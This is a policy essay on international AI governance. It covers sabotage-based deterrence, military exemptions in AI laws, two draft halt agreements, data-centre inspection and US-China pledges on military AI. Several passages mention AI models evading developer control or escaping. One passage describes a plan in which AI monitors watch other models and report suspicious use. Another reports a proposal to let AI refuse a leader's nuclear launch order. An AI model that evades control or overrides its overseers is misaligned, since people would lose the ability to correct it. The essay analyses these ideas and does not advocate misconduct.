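Restarting AI development is a poor way to punish cheating, because it returns the victim to the race it wanted to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotage instead. They expect that any great power would attack a rival's AI project before the rival turned its lead into lasting dominance or risked losing control of its systems. If both countries knew this, neither would start such a project. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

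A state might begin by covertly sabotaging a rival's training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, to bombing data centres, and finally to threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. He expects this process of AI improving AI to take months, which would leave time to detect and disrupt it.

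The most detailed criticism is in *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI promotes a rival policy, a halt to advanced AI development, but its objections are specific. It thinks fully automated research is too late a red line, because an ordinary programming system might take only a short time to become a decisive weapon. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Each new model might make researchers slightly faster, with no obvious point when research became automated. This would also be a problem for a halt agreement with the same trigger.

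Another weakness is that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the proposal assumes, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them. A state could threaten other targets until its rival agreed to inspections, but that would be closer to blackmail than to deterrence.

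Sabotage also seems unlikely to stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and could go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them, though a few games are weak evidence. A delay of some months would do little to deter a government that thinks it can win permanent dominance. To threaten greater damage, a state would have to attack a wider range of targets and accept a greater risk of war.

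Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a victim may not know who attacked it, and that nobody can be sure they could retaliate. With nuclear missiles, there was much less doubt about who had attacked or whether the victim could retaliate.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. The warning is plausible, and Pruet and colleagues also find that a trailing country has a stronger reason to attack if AI brings a sudden, decisive advantage than if its benefits arrive gradually. But a reason to attack does not by itself make deterrence stable, because a trailing country that expects its chances of success to fall has a reason to attack early. Dung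 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that technological advances could also make deterrence temporary.

Sabotage might work better as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. In Gan's game, setting the cheater back three months would give the victim three more months to respond, a large gain when the critical window is 6.9 months. Inspectors would supply the evidence that MAIM lacks, and a signed limit would make the red line clearer. Sabotage could still start a war, and the cheater might deny that it had cheated.

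Other writers would rather reduce the advantage a country could gain from a breakthrough than threaten countries that pursue one. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough, much as hardened silos and submarines would have let the superpowers withstand a first strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that can survive being second for a while has less reason to strike first, and its rival has less to gain by cheating. But such defences would take years to build, and better AI would help to build them, which gives each government another reason not to halt.

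MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Factories and data centres are easier to watch than research, and a state could act before anyone had automated AI research. In Gan's model, response time shrinks as computing power grows during the pause, so a limit on computing power would also slow that loss. But both countries would have to give up chips they want for their economies as well as their armed forces, before any model had shown the dangerous ability.

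## Military exemptions in AI law

Governments have already had to decide whether binding AI rules should apply to their own militaries and intelligence agencies. Since 2024, the European Union, the Council of Europe, California and New York have all adopted binding AI rules, and none of them puts a firm limit on military AI. The reasons differ, and some provide little evidence of how a government would respond to a halt to AI development.

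### France and the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets safety and transparency requirements for AI in the EU. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor.

The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's first draft excluded only systems that were purely military, according to ECNL (2022), a non-profit legal centre. France then pushed hard for a wider exclusion. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes minutes of an ambassadors' meeting on November 18, 2022, at which the French representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria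 later supported the French position. These nine countries have more than 40 percent of the EU's population, and governments representing over 35 percent can block a law of this kind, so the Act might well have failed without the exclusion.

According to Maggiore and colleagues, the French government wanted police and other authorities to be free to watch public spaces whenever they cited national security. This mattered more to France than protecting a future lead in AI. France also had nothing to gain from a stricter text, because EU law does not bind Russia or China, and a rule on military AI would have restrained only European armies. A halt agreement would at least offer a rival's restraint in return.

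The official reasons for the exemptions, set out in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, are that international law is the better framework for AI in military operations and that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU's highest court could still narrow the national security exclusion, because Article 2(3) exempts private companies as well as governments. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points to the court's 2020 ruling that such exceptions cover only what governments do themselves, and that EU law applies once a private company takes part.

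Governments have shown no wish to revisit military exemptions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left the military exclusion in Article 2 unchanged, although it changed two other paragraphs of that article and added a new one.

### One product for soldiers and civilians

The word "exclusively" matters a great deal because most frontier models have both military and civilian users. Under Recital 24, a company that sells the same system to a bank and an army must comply, but the army's military use of the system falls outside the Act, even if the product was made for civilians. If police use a military system, even temporarily, the system must meet the civilian rules.

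The exclusion also refers only to "AI systems", the finished products, and not to the general-purpose models they are built on, for which the Act has separate rules. A company that sells a frontier model to the public therefore probably keeps its duties under the Act however the armed forces use the model. A ministry that trained a model only for its own use would probably have no duties under the Act.

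Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers that serve both civilian and military markets to need two versions of a product, one that complies with civilian rules and one that does not, and doubts that the second would be profitable. A supplier could instead sell the compliant version to both markets. Civilian rules would then shape what armies can buy, a side effect that the Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) warns defence officials about.

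AI developed for military use can also move into civilian use. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who argues that checking a system when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards may make a system reliable for its military buyer, but they do not let civilian regulators examine it. Besliu adds that no EU institution has the authority to track AI from EU-funded defence projects once the projects end.

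### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member states joined the negotiations, including the United States, Israel and Japan but not China. The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

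The Council of Europe's AI convention treats security and defence differently. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. The Council of Europe's (2024) report on the text explains that these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights treaties, and respect democratic institutions. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the convention still covers the civilian ones.

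The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence entirely. The wording comes from the Council's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The exclusion is therefore poor evidence of how much governments value military AI, since the Council could hardly have regulated defence anyway.

The national security exception was more of a choice. Vogiatzoglou finds it hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, has no such exclusion. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the exception a blanket exemption. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* attributes the convention's exemptions to the need to satisfy many nations at once. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested whether the same governments would have signed a stricter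 text.

### California and New York

Two American states regulate frontier developers directly. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

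Neither law would apply to a federal agency that trained its own model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a developer as a "person" and limits that word to nongovernmental bodies. California's law has no such definition, but a state generally cannot regulate the federal government.

A company that trains a model for the government does fall under the laws, with large gaps. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains three:

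- Risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" do not count as catastrophic risks.
- A company may black out parts of its published documents to protect national security, although it must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years.
- The law gives way wherever it strictly conflicts with a contract between the company and a federal agency.

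New York's act has the first two but not the third. In California, the Pentagon could apparently override a duty to publish by requiring secrecy in a contract. Neither law makes clear whether the danger of a model escaping its developer's control during a lawful military project would count as a catastrophic risk or be excluded as a product of federal activity.

The state laws apply earlier in a model's development than the EU's rules do, which brings them closer to what a halt would need. Under them, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, whereas the EU's rules, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, do not cover research and development before a system or model reaches the market. But the California and New York laws mostly require documents and reports, and neither would stop a training run because the model had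 become too capable.

### Uranium for submarines

Nuclear inspection rules contain an older exemption, which states negotiated carefully. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine reactors. Some of those reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb.

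Paragraph 14 of the standard inspection agreement therefore lets a country withdraw material from inspection for a military use the treaty allows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) explains that the provision was meant to accommodate naval reactors. The country must inform the agency, according to the text quoted in Philippe (2014), and the two must then make an arrangement, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. The country must also promise that the material will not go into explosives, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

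No country has withdrawn material in this way, although the provision is more than 50 years old. Brazil, which is developing its own nuclear submarine, began talks with the agency in 2022 under a similar clause. Australia is also negotiating, because the United States and Britain plan to help it acquire nuclear submarines through the AUKUS partnership.

The AUKUS plan has drawn strong objections. According to one, which the IAEA circulated to its members in 2024, the fuel would amount to four tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 160 bombs. Other estimates start at about two tonnes. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, the three partners reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the IAEA will be able to meet its technical objectives throughout the submarines' lives. The partners' agreement forbids the transfer of any nuclear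 material until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA. Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating that arrangement in June 2026.

The exemption in paragraph 14 has a clean record mostly because nobody has used it. Armed forces would use an exemption for military AI from the first day. That exemption would also be much broader. Paragraph 14 covers submarine reactors, which the treaty never banned because they are not bombs, whereas a halt that let armed forces keep training stronger models would exempt the activity it was meant to stop.

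Checking would also be harder than it is with uranium. Uranium withdrawn from inspection can be returned, and inspectors can weigh it to see whether any is missing. An AI model is a file that can be copied, so if a ministry trained one on exempt chips, inspectors could count every chip afterwards and still not know what the ministry had built or how many copies it had made.

The United States and China would not need paragraph 14, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states and so exempts them from the comprehensive inspections that other members must accept. That concession helped make the treaty possible, but a similar one would not work for a halt to AI development, because it would exempt the two countries that are most important to restrain.

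### What an exemption would do to a halt

The main argument for exempting military programmes from a halt is that governments might then sign. The nine EU states could probably have blocked the AI Act, and a refusal by either the United States or China would be enough to prevent a halt. An exemption would also keep foreign inspectors out of secret military sites, which would remove much of the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. It might not weaken the halt much at first, because private companies train the leading American models and the Pentagon buys from them, so a halt on civilian training would stop most of the work.

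A halt on civilian AI development that exempted military work would probably shift development to military contracts. Companies would have idle data centres and engineers, and the defence ministry would be the only customer that could lawfully ask for a stronger model. Without building anything itself, the ministry could contract with a company to train the model it would otherwise have trained for civilian use, on the same chips. Each government would expect the others to do this and would have good reason to go first.

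Verification could not solve the problem, because exempt military programmes would not violate the agreement. Discovering a secret programme deters cheating in Gan's model, but a rival that discovers a legal programme has no grounds for complaint and can respond only by expanding its own. The exemption would also become more valuable as the halt went on, since military models would keep improving while other models did not.

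Moving development into military programmes could make it more dangerous. Fewer outside researchers would see the models, and the pressure to keep up with a rival country would remain. If a model escaped or spread, civilians in both countries would suffer from a project their governments had exempted from the agreement.

A rule on product safety can tolerate such a gap much better, because each product that follows the rule makes somebody safer even if other products are exempt. The Commission's examples of who must follow the AI Act include a company that makes software for screening job applications and a bank that uses it. If an army uses worse software to screen recruits, the recruits may suffer, but the bank's applicants are as well protected as before. The exemption can still do serious harm, especially to people the authorities watch in the name of national security, but most of that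 harm comes from the exempt uses.

A halt works only if nobody exceeds the limit. One exempt training run could produce the capability the agreement was meant to prevent, and a rival would then have a strong reason to resume its own training. For the same reason, a halt could not copy the AI Act's exclusion of research before release. That exclusion makes sense when the danger comes from a product in use, but a halt has to cover training itself.

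A narrower exemption would cover the use of AI models but not their training, much as the 2015 pledge let both governments keep hacking for national security. Armed forces could keep their existing models but not train new ones beyond the common limit, which would prevent the easiest way of evading the halt. They would still have to give up the next model and let someone check that military data centres were not training it.

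## Military programmes in two draft halt agreements

Two research groups have drafted plans that would put nearly all the large clusters of AI chips in the United States and China under foreign inspection. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt the development of stronger general-purpose models until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow development, pause it for about five years and then let it resume. Both would still let armies use AI models, so a rival would need proof that a secret military data centre was only running a model and not training its successor.

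### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Its draft therefore has no trigger capability. It limits arithmetic operations and chips from the start:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval, monitoring and listed techniques only |
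| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent | Only in declared, monitored sites |

Sixteen H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. These chips would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the rules would rarely affect hobbyists, though they would affect every leading developer. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the permitted amount, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The threshold in California's SB 53 is a hundred times higher than that limit.

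A limit on training alone would lose its effect over time, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 10²² in four years. The draft would therefore restrict research on better general training methods, on training spread across scattered clusters, and on more powerful or efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.

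### What armies would keep and lose

MIRI's draft contains no military exemption. Each government agrees to obey the limits itself and to impose them on companies, so a defence ministry is bound by the same limits as a private developer. The agreement's technical body could approve exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology, but the United States and China could each veto them. The US military could therefore get an exception to train AI only if China did not veto it.

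Armed forces could keep using their existing models. The Pentagon could still use them to sort intelligence and draft plans, and the NSA to look for software flaws. Both countries could also keep developing narrow systems, such as software that helps a drone recognise a vehicle, as long as the work did not advance general AI. A drone carries far less computing power than 16 H100s, so its own chips would not be monitored.

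Armies would have to give up the next frontier model, and they would find it almost impossible to train even a medium-sized one in secret. If the NSA wanted to train a model on intercepted messages using more than 10²² operations, it would have to give the technical body all its code and supervised access to the messages. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the training in writing. No intelligence agency is likely to accept that, so in practice secret training would be limited to 10²² operations.

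MIRI expected armed forces to object to any monitoring. One clause allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. MIRI acknowledges that this unequal treatment might make the agreement look unfair. But the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and operators must switch off any chips whose use the body cannot verify. Each country can veto the body's decisions, so either could presumably block a shutdown of its own military site, but the other would then have to decide whether to stay in the agreement.

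### Catching and punishing a secret programme

The draft requires continuous monitoring at declared sites because occasional visits would not be enough. By MIRI's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level of training in less than three hours.

MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden data centre with 10,000 chips, but is unsure about one with 1,000. The smaller site could exceed the agreement's training limit in 12 days. With today's algorithms, that would not be enough to train a frontier model, because the site would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for one.

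A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the agreement's council approved the request by consensus, the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own military bases. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. The newer rule is probably easier for the two governments to accept, but it makes their violations harder to detect.

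MIRI hopes whistleblowers will reveal what spies cannot, including secret work inside military facilities. Governments would have to protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum. An officer could then lawfully tell a rival power about a secret programme, an act most governments would normally treat as espionage.

Punishment would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, or in an emergency, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging AI projects, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacking state would have to publish its reasons, limit itself to stopping the dangerous work, and end its action once the threat was gone. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate. MIRI wrote these rules down because it thinks a clear threat deters better than a vague one and is harder to abuse.

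Its precedents include the 2025 American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither country had nuclear weapons. If American aircraft bombed a Chinese military data centre, or the reverse, a promise not to retaliate would be worth very little. The threat is more believable against a smaller country than between the United States and China, the two members that matter most.

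### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a story. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor's account of how the deal works, begins in the late 2020s. After several shocks, such as the release of Mythos, an American president proposes joint regulation and China agrees. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and power use. They then move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. From the early 2030s they raise a common ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. They use these expert-level systems to work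 on AI safety, and development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

An exempt military data centre would not fit the plan, which sends all new and existing chips to audited sites. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They assume a cheating government would use the other 1.5 percent to train the most dangerous military AI it could, and estimate that the government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage that way.

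Companies could keep selling the permitted models, and anyone in the world could use them, presumably including armies. If so, armies would give up the hope of a lead over each other but would keep getting better tools until the pause, which is a smaller sacrifice than MIRI asks for. However, they would lose some secrecy, because AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the expert-level models did and report anything suspicious to people. An American general who asked such a model how to defend Taiwan would not want a Chinese system monitoring the exchange.

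Plan A proposes a much larger military concession for 2040. Once researchers were sure that AI systems were safe, governments would give the systems the final say over nuclear weapons, so that an AI could refuse a leader who wanted to launch missiles for no reason. This would reverse one of the few things the United States and China have settled, their 2024 agreement to restrict AI control of nuclear weapons.

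### Data centres as hostages

Each country would also place computing power where the other could destroy it. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would have data centres in Canada and the United States would have them in Mongolia. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". If one country broke the deal, the other could destroy its data centres but would lose its own.

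Friedman doubts that this would be stable. Unlike missiles in submarines, a data centre cannot be hidden, so in a crisis its owner might strike first rather than wait to lose it. An army would also be reluctant to run its intelligence work on chips that its main enemy could destroy at the start of a war.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nobody would know for certain when to strike. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous. A country could also attack for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, for example, Beijing might gain from destroying both countries' data centres.

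The same critique points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that stage. In one episode, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban it. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better idea. He still thought that openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation. Openness may do so, but mutual vulnerability creates a new danger, and a government would want to know how to avoid it before signing.

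### Inspecting a data centre that does secret work

Suppose an intelligence agency uses 20,000 chips to search intercepted messages with an old model. Inspectors need to know how many chips there are, whether the agency is training a model or only running one, and whether any chips have been moved elsewhere, but they do not need to read the messages.

Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, that monitoring could inadvertently reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security. It could also show how a leading laboratory organises its training. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in older arms agreements.

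MIRI's draft lists several methods of checking, and they differ in how much they give away:

| Method | What it helps to establish | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and measuring power | The size of the site and how busy it is | Spare capacity, and surges of work in a crisis |
| Slowing the connections between chips | That the site can run models but not train large ones | The layout of its network |
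| Having the chips record their own use | How much computing took place and of what kind | Work schedules and breakdowns |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | That the operator's declarations are true | The code and data, unless a sealed system does the repeating |

Slowing the connections between chips is the most promising method for a military site. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, while chips that run a finished model need to exchange much less. Inspectors could fit slow cables and check that they stayed in place without seeing the agency's data. The method would fail if someone found an efficient way to train over slow connections, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research on distributed training.

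Much of the other equipment does not exist yet. MIRI cites an estimate that chips that can monitor themselves securely, even against a hostile government, would take two to five years to develop. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology it needs would take one or two years. But Friedman reports that the project's assessment lists core work on inspections and on preventing leaks as not started or behind schedule. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists two unfinished tasks that matter especially to armed forces: refitting data centres so that they can run models but not train them, and auditing AI without exposing private data.

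Even good equipment might check the wrong thing, because MIRI's draft concentrates on training. MIRI chose that focus because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. It warns that if models could do such research, inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them. Slow cables would then prove little, because an agency that was only running a model might be using it to design a better one. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know what the agency was asking the model to do, which an intelligence agency has to keep secret. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so a halt meant to protect military secrets becomes harder to design the longer governments wait.

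### How better monitoring can increase exposure

Daley argues that better technology can make verification reveal more about a country. Software that detects a banned training run can also combine routine records with satellite images and data on hiring and power use to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. A government must also consider what future software might extract from records that its rival stores today.

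Daley expects this to produce a vicious circle. A government that fears exposure hands over less data. Its rival is then less sure that the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks expose more, which increases the government's fear.

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Inspections could help distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also be used for spying. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have needed inspections. If negotiators of an AI halt could not agree on how to inspect military data centres, they might also leave those out, creating a military exemption that nobody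 had intended.

As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system would separate the answer to one question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, from everything else it could detect. The inspected country could check what inspectors had collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but Daley calls it a conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state. No safeguard can control what spies learn elsewhere.

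The circle is plausible, but its effect has not been measured, and the X-ray checks under the INF Treaty are evidence that countries can escape it. A data centre is harder to filter because its owner can change the software in minutes without changing the building or the chips. Daley recommends that the two countries test methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, a pace far too slow for AI.

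Daley also considers a more modest agreement than a halt, under which both countries could continue development but would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Daley thinks even this would appeal to them only if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting one.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would want either plan

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that a shared danger does not settle who gains and who loses. The plan gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Those terms might persuade Beijing, but they are the ones Washington would most dislike. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. MIRI admits that the United States would lose its technological lead under MIRI's own agreement.

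China may not think it needs a deal. Plan A assumes that China will be losing the race and will welcome an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI models would ruin it. Friedman adds that the Communist Party could fully understand the danger of advanced AI and still prefer weaker systems under its own control to an agreement that exposed its research and restricted its armed forces.

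The scenario's author conceded that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or did not think a gap of a few months could be fatal, but said the United States would then have more reason to want one. The missile agreements of 1972 give this some support, since they became possible only when the superpowers were roughly equal. But a deal needs both countries to want it at the same time, and the author explained only why one or the other might.

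Friedman also thinks Plan A exaggerates an American president's power, because Congress, the courts, the states and private companies all have a say. The June export order shows that these limits can be overstated, since the Commerce Department got two of the world's strongest models switched off overnight. But binding the country for a decade is much harder, because the next president could reverse such an order as easily as the government lifted this one.

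MIRI accepts that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. It expects that to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to make them act. Friedman criticises Plan A for making the same assumption, because the assumption treats disagreement as a lack of information. A 10 percent risk might persuade a government to sign. But in Gan's example, a government can still gain from cheating when a lone breakout carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, so inspections would still be needed.

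MIRI's case for acting early is stronger. It wrote in 2025 that governments probably did not yet have large secret data centres for AI, but might build them as they recognised AI's strategic importance. Acting before they are built would make inspectors' work easier, because these would be the hardest sites to check.

### Joining in stages and getting out

MIRI does not expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once. It sketches one possible path in six stages:

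1. The two leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure lines between officials, warn each other of major training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and the data centres that house them.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
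4. They put the full agreement into force.
5. They use the time it gives them to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They develop it safely.

Friedman also favours gradual steps, including notifications, hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic abilities, and some relief from export controls in return for cooperation. Inspectors would begin with declared civilian data centres, which is sensible because officials could test the equipment where a leak would do the least harm. But this postpones the hardest question, which is whether military commanders would allow the equipment into their own data centres. The yearly reports in the second stage would be an earlier test of willingness, if the two countries included military systems in them.

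Leaving MIRI's agreement would be far harder than joining it. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, twice the notice the ABM Treaty required. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards the remaining members could still attack any project to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to stop a country from joining, building up its computing power under the agreement and then racing ahead. But an army would also lose most of its existing AI if its country left, so a cautious defence ministry might advise against joining.

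Plan A includes an exit because its planners do not expect the deal to last. Friedman reports that they see about a 48 percent chance of it collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. *Introducing Plan A* gives other reasons for a time limit: hidden projects would slowly advance, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on ordinary university equipment. The planners therefore want to finish the safety research before the agreement fails. MIRI would keep its restrictions until safety methods had a several-year record of success, however long that took.

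The danger is that Plan A could fail before the research is finished. Tom Davidson notes in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the two countries would hold back software while their computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, they could use all those chips for AI research, and the race would go much faster than if they had never paused. The response window in Gan's model shrinks for a similar reason.

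*Additional research for Plan A* responds that a version of the plan could limit computing power instead of algorithms, and that this would be easier to enforce. MIRI's draft already allows its council to cap the production of AI chips for the same reason. A cap would make a collapse less dangerous, but would also leave both armed forces with less computing power to run the models they were allowed to keep.

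## Human control of military AI: refusal in A Coruña, agreement in Shenzhen

MIRI's path to a halt begins with a promise about how AI is used, and the United States and China have already made such promises. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in February 2026, both governments declined to endorse a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. In November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi extended the principle of human control to other military decisions.

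### One decision about nuclear weapons

The 2024 pledge took a year of diplomacy. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, trace it to November 2023, when the two governments recognised that they needed formal talks on AI. The governments held their first official dialogue in Geneva six months later. Camp and Bachman, writing for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, call the results of the talks modest and the nuclear pledge the most significant of them.

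The pledge is a statement by two leaders, without the force of a treaty or any means of verification. It covers only the decision to launch, which a person must make. AI may still warn of incoming missiles, suggest targets or predict an enemy's response, and a president who launched because of a false AI warning would not be breaking the pledge.

### Twenty principles in A Coruña

The declaration that both countries declined came from a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea. Superpower support has shrunk with each summit, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

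| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

The A Coruña document contains 20 principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, countries affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They also supported risk assessments, thorough testing and proper training for operators. They would tell each other how they oversee military AI at home, but only "where consistent with national security".

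RSIS notes that the A Coruña declaration includes only two of the five main recommendations made by an international commission linked to the summits. It omits a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Such control was the one point on which Washington and Beijing had already agreed.

Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 endorsed the declaration on February 5. The number had reached 40 by late February and 45 by July, according to the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Three of the 45 (France, Britain and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine endorsed the declaration while fighting a war. Poland and the Baltic states, which had recently left the mine treaty or were about to, are not on the list. Finland, which also left the treaty out of fear of Russia, is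 on it, so that fear did not determine whether Russia's neighbours endorsed the declaration.

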